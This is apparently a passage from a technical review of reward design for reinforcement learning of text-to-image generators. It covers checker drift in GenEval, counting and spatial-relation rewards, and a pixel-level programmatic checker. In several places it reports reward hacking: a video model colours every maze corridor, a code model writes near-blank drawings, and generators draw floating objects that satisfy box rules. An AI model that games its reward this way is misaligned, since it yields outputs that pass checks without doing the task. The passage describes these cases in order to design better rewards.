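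The scores of 0.95 on GenEval and 0.92 for text come from two different models. Each improved only slightly at the other's task, scoring 0.66 in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Their method, DiffusionNFT, trained a single model to score 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 for text in 1,700 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps for GenEval alone.

Later methods have mostly made training faster, because there was little room left to raise the scores. Nahim and colleagues report that one of them, Advantage Weighted Matching, learns up to 24 times faster than Flow-GRPO. *PromptRL* (2026) reached 0.97 on GenEval and 0.98 for written text. Its comparison lists Flow-GRPO at 0.92 and DiffusionNFT at 0.88, both several points below the figures in their own papers. A difference of two or three points between papers may therefore reflect different test conditions.

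A generator can also reach such scores without reinforcement learning. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) applied best-of-N sampling to FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a recent model that scored 85.0% on GenEval. The model drew 32 images for each prompt, and the one that a VLM ranked highest was kept. This raised the overall score to 96.4% and the counting score from 80% to 98%, but it requires generating 32 times as many images.

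### How far the checker has drifted from human judgment

Flow-GRPO uses the same checker for its reward and its GenEval score, so only people or a different checker can find that checker's mistakes.

When GenEval came out in 2023, its checker agreed with people on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human annotators were unanimous. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided, for a total of 23,226 judgments. The largest gap between GenEval's score and the annotators' was 17.7 points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which scored 75.4 on GenEval and 93.1 with the annotators.

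So the checker was much too strict with this generator. The 17.7 points are the difference between two overall scores, not the share of images the checker got wrong. That share may well be larger, because an image wrongly passed cancels out one wrongly failed.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
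| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

(Some gaps differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.) The checker scored the oldest generator slightly too high and has become stricter with newer ones. Flow-GRPO's starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, is not in the table. Its two closest relatives have gaps of 5.4 and 7.4, so 17.7 probably overstates the problem for that model. The audit also didn't include any models trained with Flow-GRPO. Its results may not apply to them, because their training favoured images that this checker accepts.

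Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in the generated images. In COCO's photographs, a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew tables like that, and the detector recognised them. Bagel, a 2025 model, drew a good dining table that looked different, and the detector labelled it a bench.

The checker also makes mistakes with unusual colours. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo-4o* that it often fails correct images of a green hotdog, which they attribute to the weak association between hotdogs and green. They also found that it can miscount when some objects are partly hidden behind others. Kamath and colleagues report that the checker has trouble blanking out the background visible through holes in objects, so the colour behind an object can affect the answer.

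Mun and colleagues used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to re-check 227 images that GenEval had failed. The images came from their method, which repeatedly checks and corrects an image without retraining the generator. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct, including 35 of 41 for counting, 29 of 41 for single colours and 75 of 90 for prompts with two colours. GenEval's checker had counted only two apples in an image of three, found no carrot in a picture of a blue carrot, and called a red apple pink.

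GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, and nobody reports checking its verdicts against people's. The 84% is a share of the rejected images only, so it doesn't show what share of all correct images GenEval rejects or how often it accepts bad ones. Wrongly accepted images are more dangerous in training than wrongly rejected ones.

However, a checker can also be too strict. If it rejects modern-looking dining tables but accepts those seen from above with chairs around them, the reward pushes the generator towards the tables it accepts. The generator's images may become easier for a 2022 detector to recognise without matching the prompt any better. The risk is probably greatest for newer generators, where the gap is largest.

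The best current generators have almost solved GenEval, by human judgment. All four recent models in the audit scored about 95% or higher when given more detailed versions of the prompts. GenEval 2, the replacement benchmark, has prompts that call for up to seven of an object and combine more requirements. It also replaces the detector with a VLM that answers a question about each requirement.

### Counting beyond about five

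Training a model with rewards for small object counts does little to improve its accuracy on large ones. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested Flow-GRPO's GenEval model on larger counts. Training had raised the paper's measure of exact counting by 0.32 on prompts for two to four objects, but by only 0.017 on prompts for 10 to 16, which is hard to distinguish from no change. A different generator, trained with rewards for two to seven objects, did slightly better. On prompts for 10 to 30 objects, it drew the right number in 11.2% of images, compared with 5.7% before training. Most of these successes came from prompts for 10 or 11 objects, and the rate for 12 or more was 3.5%.

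A reward for larger counts needs a checker that can count them accurately. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that larger counts are hard for automatic judges. Its rule was to include a number in its experiments only if the cautious estimate of accuracy at that count was 85% or higher for both of its judges. The people who labelled the test images saw the name of the object but not the requested number, so the number couldn't sway them. They still disagreed on some cases at first, and the final instructions tell them to count every separate, recognisable object, including partly hidden ones.

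Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't remove the problem. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) showed a VLM 1,140 generated images and asked, for each number in a range, whether the image contained exactly that many objects. The VLM answered 97% of the questions correctly. However, one wrong answer is enough to leave an image's count uncertain or wrong, and the VLM accepted only the right number for about 90% of images. This rate was 100% for chairs and traffic lights but 63% for dresser fronts. For about 5% of all images, the VLM accepted a single wrong number, so such an image could earn full reward for the wrong count.

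### Turning a detector into a differentiable critic

Backpropagation can't use a detector's count, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. Some earlier methods therefore used networks that directly estimate a count that varies smoothly with the image. In *D2D*, Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu (2025) found that these networks count small numbers of objects less accurately than detectors do, and developed a way to get gradients from a detector instead.

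A detector gives each candidate box a raw score $z_i$ and counts the box if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. D2D replaces this hard cut-off with a sigmoid $\sigma$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_i - \tau)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is, and the best value was 300. At that steepness, with the threshold at 20% confidence, a box with 21% confidence adds nearly 1 to the count and a box with 19% adds almost nothing, so the sum is very close to the detector's real count. But the curve is also flat nearly everywhere, so it gives almost no gradient there.

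Yoo and colleagues solved this by multiplying each term by the box's distance from the threshold. When the image has too many objects, they minimise

$$L = \sum_i \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_i - \tau)\big)\,(z_i - \tau)$$

The sigmoid selects the boxes that currently count, and the second factor lowers their scores until one drops below the threshold. When there are too few objects, both differences change sign, and the scores of the boxes below the threshold rise. The process stops once the count is right.

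D2D changes the random noise from which the image starts instead of training the generator. The gradient passes back through the detector and the generator, whose weights stay fixed, to a small network that adjusts the noise. The new starting point mixes 20% original noise with 80% output from the small network. Using none of the original noise gave slightly better counts but left patchy marks on the images. The generators in these experiments produce an image in a single step, which keeps the chain of calculations short. Adjusting the noise still takes 11 to 21 seconds on average and has to be repeated for every new image.

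On 200 prompts asking for two to ten objects, D2D raised the accuracy of the generator SDXL-Turbo from 27% to 56%, as judged by a separate counting model. With the plain sum $f$ as the target, accuracy reached only 32%, so most of the gain came from the extra factor. D2D fixed about 40% of the images that had too many objects and 42% of those that had too few, but only 73% of the images that started with the right count kept it.

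The results depended heavily on the object. Accuracy for umbrellas and vases rose from 2.5% to 52.5%, but wine glasses and bottles improved by only five points each. Yoo and colleagues suggest that detectors may need extra training on difficult objects such as these, which are partly transparent. Large numbers remained difficult here too, with accuracy rising from 2.6% to 9.9% on prompts for 11 to 20 objects.

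## Rewards for spatial relations

A spatial relation involves at least two objects, and sometimes also the direction in which one of them faces. Prompts commonly state five kinds:

- **Two-dimensional position**, as in "a bench left of a bear", which depends only on where things are in the flat picture.
- **Depth**, as in "a palm tree behind an umbrella", which depends on distance from the camera.
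- **Orientation**, as in "a dog facing away from a fountain".
- **Containment**, as in "a cat inside a box", as opposed to on top of it or in front of it.
- **Position from an object's own viewpoint**, as in "a cup on the driver's left". If the driver faces the viewer, that cup belongs on the right of the picture.

GenEval tests only the first kind. Its position prompts use "left of", "right of", "above" and "below".

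### How a box rule checks "left of"

The simplest rule compares the centres of the two boxes the detector draws. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) gives an example where this fails. The centre of a chair's box is slightly to the left of the centre of a television's, so the rule classifies the chair as being on the left, although a person would say it is on neither side. Using the centres of the objects' outlines gives the same wrong answer.

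Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, added a margin for this reason. The bench counts as left of the bear if

$$x_{\text{bench}} < x_{\text{bear}} - 0.1\,(w_{\text{bench}} + w_{\text{bear}})$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ is its width. If the bench's box is 300 pixels wide and the bear's is 200, the bench's centre has to be more than 50 pixels to the left of the bear's. That is a lenient test. Two boxes of these widths standing side by side would have centres 250 pixels apart, so objects that overlap a good deal can still pass.

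The factor of 0.1 gave the best agreement with human annotators, who were told to judge left and right from the viewer's perspective, treating the picture as flat. On position prompts, the checker agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. These figures are slightly inflated because image generators in 2023 failed most position prompts, and an image with a missing object is easy to mark as wrong.

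### Where the rule breaks

Suppose a bear 300 pixels wide stands in front of a bench 400 pixels wide and hides all but the bench's right end. Their true centres are 50 pixels apart and the margin is 70, so the bench counts as neither left nor right of the bear. But if the detector draws its box around only the visible part of the bench, the box is 100 pixels wide and its centre is 200 pixels to the right of the bear's. The margin shrinks to 40, and the image counts as "a bench right of a bear", though most people would say the bench is behind the bear. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* that the GenEval reward often makes mistakes when one object hides part of another.

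Mirrors cause a different error. If a cup is to the left of a candle and a mirror is to the right of both, the reflection reverses their order, so the picture shows, from left to right, a cup, a candle, a reflected candle and a reflected cup. If the detector misses the real cup and boxes its reflection, the rule places the cup to the right of the candle.

A rule that compares bounding boxes can't check "behind", because a box has a horizontal and a vertical position but no depth. A common fix is to estimate depth from the image with a second network. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts that say what an image should not contain, compares the two objects' estimated depths and gives no verdict when the depths are too similar. A reward based on this check would still need a value for those cases.

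Boxes also don't reliably show orientation, because a dog's box can look the same whether or not the dog faces the fountain. Judging a relation from an object's own viewpoint also requires knowing which way the object faces. *SpatialMem* (2026), a system that answers questions about the layout of filmed rooms, measures the signed angle between the direction a reference object faces and the line from it to a second object. The angle shows whether the second object is to the left, to the right, in front or behind.

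### Why position scores started so low

Despite these faults, the box rule produced the largest gain in Flow-GRPO, raising Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on position prompts from 0.24 to 0.99. The original model could usually draw the objects, scoring 0.78 on prompts that only asked for two objects. If the objects in position prompts are about as hard to draw, it placed them correctly in roughly 31% of the images that contained both, compared with 25% for choosing one of the four directions at random.

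Increasing model size alone did not fix errors in spatial relations. Ghosh and colleagues tested three sizes of one generator. From the smallest to the largest, the score for two objects rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while the position scores were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.13. The largest model tended to put the first object in the prompt on the left, regardless of the position specified. Tang and colleagues attribute the spatial errors to the training captions, which list the objects in a picture but include little about how they are arranged. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the captions.

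A score of 24% left a lot of room for improvement, but it was high enough that most groups of 24 images contained a correct layout for GRPO to reinforce.

The improvement was mostly in two-dimensional relations, which the boxes measure. On T2I-CompBench++, Liu and colleagues found that the score for these relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for three-dimensional relations rose only from 0.37 to 0.45.

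Tang and colleagues tested a version of the generator FLUX.1-dev trained on the GenEval reward. Training raised its accuracy on one benchmark's basic relations from 77% to 85% with short prompts but lowered it from 76% to 58% with long ones. The trained model left out requested objects and drew maps and jackets floating in mid-air, which can still satisfy a rule based on bounding boxes.

### Asking a VLM instead

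A VLM can read any prompt and has no fixed list of relations, but open VLMs were not accurate enough to serve as a replacement when Tang and colleagues tested them. They showed the models two images and asked which one matched the prompt's spatial relations, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, chose correctly 60% of the time in its 7-billion-parameter version and 76% in its 72-billion-parameter version. Proprietary models did much better, but they are expensive to use in training because every generated image needs a score.

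Newer proprietary models still have trouble with depth. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on computer-drawn scenes in which the flat picture was misleading half the time. In one scene, a cube 1.12 units wide fits through a 1.85-unit gap between two other objects, but all three models answered that it did not. The cube is nearer the camera, so it looks too wide in the picture, at 132 pixels against 60 for the gap.

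With little reasoning time, the models were 18 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the flat picture was misleading. The gap was 7 to 29 points after excluding two relations whose misleading cases were also hard for other reasons. When Dan gave the models the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, they answered 99 to 100% of the questions correctly, so they could reason about the layout but had trouble recovering it from the picture. If such a VLM were used as a reward, it could give full marks to an image in which the requested relation holds in the flat picture but not in the scene it depicts.

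Two rewards from 2026 address this weakness. SpatialScore, from Tang and colleagues, is a VLM retrained to judge spatial relations. SpatialReward, from Zhou and colleagues, gives a VLM measurements from detectors. The training data for SpatialScore is called SpatialReward-Dataset, but it is unrelated to SpatialReward.

### SpatialScore: learning from altered prompts

Tang and colleagues trained SpatialScore on more than 80,000 pairs of images. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a prompt with several spatial relations, such as one describing a kitchen with a frying pan on the left burner, a kettle on the right one and a pot lid behind the kettle. GPT-5 then changed one or more of the relations, for example by swapping the pan and the kettle. One of three strong image generators, chosen at random, produced the images for both prompts, so that differences in style would not reveal which image matched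 the original prompt.

The first image should match the original prompt and the second should not. People checked every pair and discarded those in which the first image clearly broke any stated relation, or the second had the same layout as the first despite the changed prompt.

The reward model is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with its text output replaced by a small network that produces a score. Training raises the probability it assigns to the correct choice,

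$$P(\text{first image is better}) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid curve. A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. (The network actually outputs a mean and a spread for each image, and training averages over 1,000 scores drawn from them.)

On 365 new pairs made in the same way, SpatialScore chose correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.0% for GPT-5. Reward models trained on general human preferences scored 46% to 65%. SpatialScore and Gemini are effectively tied, since the gap is only two or three pairs, and SpatialScore had the advantage of training on pairs of this kind.

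Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*, tested SpatialScore on 5,572 pairs of their own and found it 87.5% accurate overall. Its accuracy was 98.7% on objects' positions relative to the background and 86.1% on two-dimensional position, but only 76.9% on depth and 61.7% on three-dimensional pose. They developed a competing reward, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the breakdown by property is useful. An untrained 8-billion-parameter VLM, by contrast, got 48.1% on two-dimensional position and 91.0% on pose. Training on altered prompts seems to have taught SpatialScore the relations that GPT-5 often altered, such as left and right, without making it a good judge of every spatial property.

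Tang and colleagues then used SpatialScore to train FLUX.1-dev with GRPO. They generated 24 images per prompt but updated the model on only the six best and six worst, which halved the computation for the update and gave similar results to using all 24. The table compares the resulting model with the version trained on the GenEval reward. The last four rows are accuracies on long prompts.

| | Original FLUX.1-dev | Trained on GenEval reward | Trained on SpatialScore |
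|---|---|---|---|
| Average SpatialScore | 2.18 | 3.01 | 7.81 |
| Basic relations | 76% | 58% | 85% |
| Relations that require reasoning | 65% | 48% | 68% |
| Two-dimensional layout | 82% | 45% | 89% |
| Three-dimensional layout | 74% | 41% | 80% |

The first row mainly shows that the generator learned to raise its own reward. The other rows are better evidence, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring and may make the kinds of depth mistakes that Dan describes.

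On GenEval's short prompts, the position score of the SpatialScore-trained model rose from 0.19 to 0.37, far below the 0.99 that Stable Diffusion reached by training on the GenEval check itself. Counting also improved, from 0.70 to 0.88, although SpatialScore has no separate counting rule.

### SpatialReward: measuring first, then reasoning

SpatialReward first breaks the prompt into constraints. Zhou and colleagues made about 100,000 structured descriptions of scenes, had GPT-4o turn them into ordinary prompts, and trained a VLM to recover the descriptions from the prompts. The VLM outputs a list of what the image must and must not contain.

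Specialist networks then check the simple constraints:

| Constraint | Measured by | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Detector | 1 if it finds at least one such object, otherwise 0 |
| Count | Detector | $e^{-\lvert \text{count found} - \text{count requested} \rvert}$ |
| Colour | CLIP, on the cropped object | Similarity between the best-matching colour and the requested one |
| Orientation | Network that estimates facing direction | 1 if the angle is within a set tolerance, otherwise 0 |
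| Depth order | Network that estimates distance | $e^{-\lvert \text{rank found} - \text{rank requested} \rvert}$ |
| Text | OCR program | Text similarity times the share of the text's area inside the right object |

The depth rule works like the counting rule, so an object that should be nearest to the camera but ranks second earns about 0.37.

Qwen2.5-VL scores the relations between objects. It receives the requested relation, the two objects' bounding boxes and the results of the simple checks, and writes out its reasoning before giving a score. This step is meant to distinguish relations whose boxes may look much the same, such as "on" and "above", or "above" and "inside". The final reward is the sum of the scores for the required relations minus the sum for the forbidden ones.

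To test the result, Zhou and colleagues built SpatRelBench, a benchmark of about 2,000 entries with objects from far more categories than GenEval's 80. The table shows the share of correct answers for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before training, after training on UnifiedReward (a general-purpose VLM reward model), and after training on SpatialReward. It also includes OpenAI's GPT Image 1 for comparison.

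| | Original | UnifiedReward | SpatialReward | GPT Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the right object | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Right number of texts | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Complex spatial relations | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Orientation | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Three-dimensional relations | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SpatialReward led UnifiedReward by 3 points on complex relations, but by 14 on orientation and 15 on three-dimensional relations, where it uses a dedicated network to measure the relation. SpatRelBench also uses specialist networks to score the images, so some of this lead could come from errors that the reward and the benchmark share. Even after training, the generator got orientation wrong about three times out of four.

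People also labelled 500 images as spatially correct or incorrect. SpatialReward matched their labels 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of the four other reward models tested.

Zhou and colleagues then removed one part of the reward at a time. With the full reward, the generator scored 37.1% on SpatRelBench, below the 42% in their main results, so the figures from this experiment are best compared only with each other. The score fell to 27.9% without the written reasoning, 25.9% without the forbidden relations and 21.6% without the specialist networks. On GenEval, removing the reasoning lowered the score only from 95.2% to 94.2%, presumably because boxes are enough for GenEval's four relations. Removing the specialist networks lowered it to 70.3%, close to the untrained generator's 67%.

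### Choosing between them

SpatialReward is easier to inspect than SpatialScore. When an image gets a low score, a developer can look up which constraint failed, where the boxes were and what the VLM output was. SpatialScore gives a single number for a prompt that may contain five relations, so a developer can't tell from it which relation the image got wrong.

SpatialScore should take less compute to run than SpatialReward, since it needs one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model for each image. SpatialReward runs several networks and then has a VLM write out its reasoning. But SpatialScore took more work to prepare, because people had to check more than 80,000 image pairs, while a language model wrote the training prompts for SpatialReward.

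SpatialReward covers text placement and facing direction explicitly, but it can only check what its first step extracts from the prompt. If that step drops a relation, the generator can ignore it without losing reward. If a bounding box is wrong, the VLM reasons from a false measurement. SpatialScore accepts long prompts directly, without these steps. Its errors are harder to predict, and its poor results on pose suggest that a generator could get poses wrong without losing much reward. It also learned only from pairs that differ in their layout, so its training did little to teach it to penalise a warped chair or a floating jacket.

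Tan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on both rewards and on the GenEval check, using Flow-GRPO each time. The average in the table covers seven benchmark scores, including the two layout scores.

| Reward | Average | Two-dimensional layout | Three-dimensional layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.4 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| GenEval | 51.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| SpatialReward | 77.4 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
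| SpatialScore | 80.8 | 92.1 | 78.7 |

SpatialScore improved two-dimensional layout by 9 points and made three-dimensional layout slightly worse, which fits its weakness on depth and pose. SpatialReward did not improve the average, although its developers report gains.

I would not treat this as a final ranking. Tan and colleagues trained these baselines on prompts from GenEval or its successor, not on the long prompts SpatialScore was designed for. The GenEval reward also did severe damage, far more than Liu and colleagues saw when they used a suitable KL penalty and their model kept its general preference scores. And Qwen3-VL-235B, the VLM that scored the images, chose the correct image in only 67% of two-dimensional position pairs and 69% of depth pairs in Tan and colleagues' own test.

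## Checking pixels with a program

All the spatial rewards above need a trained network to find the objects. Li and colleagues avoid this by using prompts so simple that ordinary code can read the resulting images, such as "Place the purple circle below the yellow square" on a pale pink background. Their method, Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR, September 2026), uses eight colours, three shapes, seven backgrounds and counts from one to ten. Its 46 types of constraint cover colour, shape, number, position, size, contact and containment.

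Rewards that a program can verify already existed for video before VVR, which Li and colleagues call the first framework of this kind for images. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (May 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained a video generator to solve mazes and two other puzzles, using rewards from code that read the solution from the frames. VVR applies the idea to still images and to written prompts that combine many requirements.

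### Building the scene before the prompt

If a program picks constraints at random, some of the resulting prompts will be impossible to satisfy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, when they trained language models on combinations of text constraints, such as a length limit and a required keyword. They kept a list of pairs of constraints that conflict and never put both in the same prompt.

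Checking constraints in pairs won't catch every impossible picture. Any two of "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" can be true together, but all three can't. If A contains B and B contains C, then C is inside A, so it can't also contain A.

VVR's task generator places shapes on a canvas, lists the constraints that are true of the scene, selects some of them and uses fixed templates to turn them into a prompt. Every prompt has at least one solution, because the original scene satisfies it.

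In one example, the scene has three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles. The program finds that there are as many squares as triangles, that the triangles are in one row and that the circles are not. One prompt made from this scene specifies three cyan circles, two pink triangles and "the same number of yellow squares and pink triangles", and adds three requirements about rows and columns. The prompt omits the number of squares because the comparison determines it.

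Each task also gets a complexity score. Most constraints add $1 + \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of objects involved, so a constraint on two objects adds 2 and one on four objects adds 3. The example prompt scores 27.34.

Every task has a known solution, so any reply that calls a task impossible is wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image returned no image for 39 of the 720 hardest prompts. One of its replies called a prompt contradictory because nine red squares had to be in one column but not all in the same row, although any column of nine squares meets both conditions.

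### From pixels to shapes

The checker first estimates the background colour from the pixels along the image's border. It sorts the remaining pixels by hue and makes a mask for each of the eight colours, a map of where that colour appears. It then removes isolated specks from the masks and fills small holes. Within a mask, pixels that touch, even at a corner, form a connected region, and each region is a candidate object.

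Simple measurements identify the shape. An upright square fills its bounding box, a circle fills about 79% of its box and a triangle fills half. A triangle's centre of mass is also off-centre in its box. The checker combines measurements like these into a score for each shape.

The checker can misclassify badly drawn shapes. One model drew a circle that faded from purple to pink. The purple mask covered only the upper part, which scored highest as a triangle, so the checker rejected the image.

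This checker always gives the same result for the same image, but the result can still be wrong. It depends on boundaries between colors such as purple and pink, and Li and colleagues used 3,947 human judgments to set such boundaries. They then compared the checker with people on 508 generated images, testing one constraint in each, and the two agreed on 89.4%. After they adjusted the checker using the same 508 labels, agreement rose to 94.7%. Its accuracy on new images is probably between these figures. A mistake is more likely when a prompt has a dozen constraints, because the checker can misjudge any of them.

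A generator can also exploit a fixed rule. In the maze task, Zhu and colleagues rewarded a path that connected the start to the goal without crossing a wall. When they trained without a KL penalty, the video generator learned to colour in every corridor, which connected the two points and earned the maximum reward.

### Scoring "left of"

Suppose the prompt asks for three red circles to the left of two blue squares. The checker averages the horizontal positions of the circles' centres, does the same for the squares, and subtracts:

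$$\delta = \bar{x}_{\text{squares}} - \bar{x}_{\text{circles}}$$

The constraint passes if $\delta$ is at least a margin $m$. The partial-credit score is

$$q = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \delta/m)\big)$$

If the circles' average position is 140 and the squares' is 150, then $\delta$ is 10. With a margin of 24 pixels, the code's default for "below", the image fails the constraint but gets partial credit of 10/24, or about 0.42. If the squares are on the left, it gets no credit.

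Comparing average positions can miss an outlier. Circles at 40, 60 and 290 have an average of 130, so they count as left of squares at 180 and 220, even though one circle is to the right of both squares. VVR has a separate constraint, "all left of", for the stricter meaning.

### All-or-nothing and dense scores

On the benchmark, an image succeeds only if it passes every constraint. For training, Li and colleagues use a dense reward, which gives partial credit:

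$$r_{\text{dense}} = \psi \sum_a w_a\, q_a$$

Here $q_a$ is the partial-credit score for constraint $a$, $w_a$ is its weight and $\psi$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. When the prompt includes a relation such as "left of", the objects carry 55% of the weight, relations 15%, forbidden content 15%, leftover shapes 10% and the background 5%.

The penalty factor is the product of several terms. The term for counts is 0.10 plus 0.90 times the average count score, and the term for relations is 0.25 plus 0.75 times the relation score. Unrequested shapes also lower the factor, which falls to zero when there are as many of them as requested objects. The table shows the reward for five possible images of the circles and squares, assuming that everything not mentioned is correct and that missing objects earn nothing.

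| Image | All-or-nothing | Weighted sum | Penalty factor | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One circle missing | 0 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| $\delta$ is 10 pixels instead of 24 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Squares on the left | 0 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Blank background | 0 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Without the penalty factor, an image with the squares on the wrong side would earn 0.85, and the generator could largely ignore positions. Even a blank background would earn 0.30. *Back2Struct* (2026) found this problem in a model that writes code for drawings. An early version of the reward gave separate points for code that ran and for resembling a target image. The model learned to write short programs that drew almost nothing, because they always ran and a nearly blank picture resembled a mostly blank target. The final reward requires working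 code but gives no points for it.

Partial credit is most useful when success is rare. Zhu and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward on their puzzles. It raised the model's success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%, but on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Their main training run, which gave partial credit, reached 7.9% on FlowFree.

### Results on coloured shapes

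Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on two sets of 100,000 tasks. The easy tasks have a complexity of at most 20, and each adds only one type of constraint to the colours, shapes and counts. The matched tasks have the same mix of constraints and complexity as the 10,000 tasks in the benchmark, VVRBench. Li and colleagues removed any overlap between training and test tasks. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks solved, with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 for comparison.

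| Complexity | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on matched tasks | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 12.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 97.7 |
| 16–21 | 1.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 | 98.2 |
| 21–26 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 45.6 | 91.0 |
| 26–31 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 38.4 | 81.8 |
| 31–48 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 21.8 | 65.7 |
| All tasks | 2.8 | 28.3 | 46.6 | 86.9 |

Both trained versions beat the best open model tested, FLUX.2-dev, which solved 19.2%. Training on easy tasks also helped with tasks harder than any in the training set, but the benefit shrank quickly as the tasks got more complex.

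This is because small errors add up. In the hardest range, the model trained on easy tasks had an average count score of 0.87 but got every count right in only 15% of tasks. With matched training, the model averaged 0.97 and got every count right in 48% of tasks.

A harder set, VVRBench-Challenge, has 720 tasks with complexities from 45 to 80. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, solved 21.4% of them, GPT-Image-2 solved 10.3% and the best Gemini model solved 7.4%. Sunburst's score fell from 31.7% on the easiest third to 7.9% on the hardest. Across the seven models tested, objects had the right colour in 98% of checks, but two groups that should have had the same number of objects did in only 31%. More than half of the images included objects that the prompt ruled out.

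### Transfer to ordinary prompts

Drawing coloured triangles accurately would be of little use if the skill didn't transfer to other tasks, so Li and colleagues tested their trained models on other benchmarks. They also trained models on other rewards, both alone and mixed with VVR. In the table, "text" is the accuracy of written text, "aesthetic" is a network's prediction of how attractive an image is, and "five rewards" combines GenEval, GenEval 2, text and two general-purpose reward models.

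| Training reward | VVRBench | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.616 | 0.237 | 0.476 | 5.517 |
| VVR, easy | 0.283 | 0.729 | 0.268 | 0.587 | 5.483 |
| VVR, matched | 0.466 | 0.709 | 0.360 | 0.536 | 5.472 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.039 | 0.688 | 0.454 | 0.501 | 5.523 |
| GenEval 2 + VVR easy | 0.218 | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 5.533 |
| GenEval 2 + VVR matched | 0.335 | 0.712 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 5.516 |
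| Text | 0.036 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.962 | 5.477 |
| Text + VVR easy | 0.247 | 0.678 | 0.252 | 0.941 | 5.488 |
| Five rewards | 0.048 | 0.739 | 0.342 | 0.856 | 5.510 |
| Five rewards + VVR easy | 0.158 | 0.751 | 0.383 | 0.826 | 5.541 |

Training on easy shapes raised the GenEval score from 0.616 to 0.729, although GenEval's prompts describe real objects such as giraffes and benches. This was a higher score than training on the GenEval 2 reward produced, even though that reward's prompts also describe real objects. Most of that lead came from position (15 points) and counting (10 points), which VVR trains. The 0.729 score is still far below the 0.95 that Liu and colleagues reached by training on the GenEval check itself.

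The gain depends on which reward the model is trained on. Training on the text reward for the same number of steps raised the GenEval score only from 0.616 to 0.625.

The better text score is harder to explain, since the training images contained no letters. Liu and colleagues measured 0.59 for the same generator before any training, while Li and colleagues measured 0.476, so differences in testing can apparently change this score by as much as VVR training did. In most of these tests, Li and colleagues used different random seeds for the original model and the trained ones. They also gave no error ranges for comparisons with the original model, so small differences from the first row of the table may be noise. The GenEval gain is probably too large to be noise.

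The human comparison is stronger evidence because both models used the same seeds and the annotators didn't know which model made which image. Three people compared images for 160 prompts from outside VVR. Counting ties as half a win, they preferred the model trained on easy shapes 71.6% of the time, with a 95% interval of 66% to 77%. Half of the prompts came from GenEval and GenEval 2, which test the skills VVR trains, but the model also won 75% of the time on DrawBench, whose prompts are more varied.

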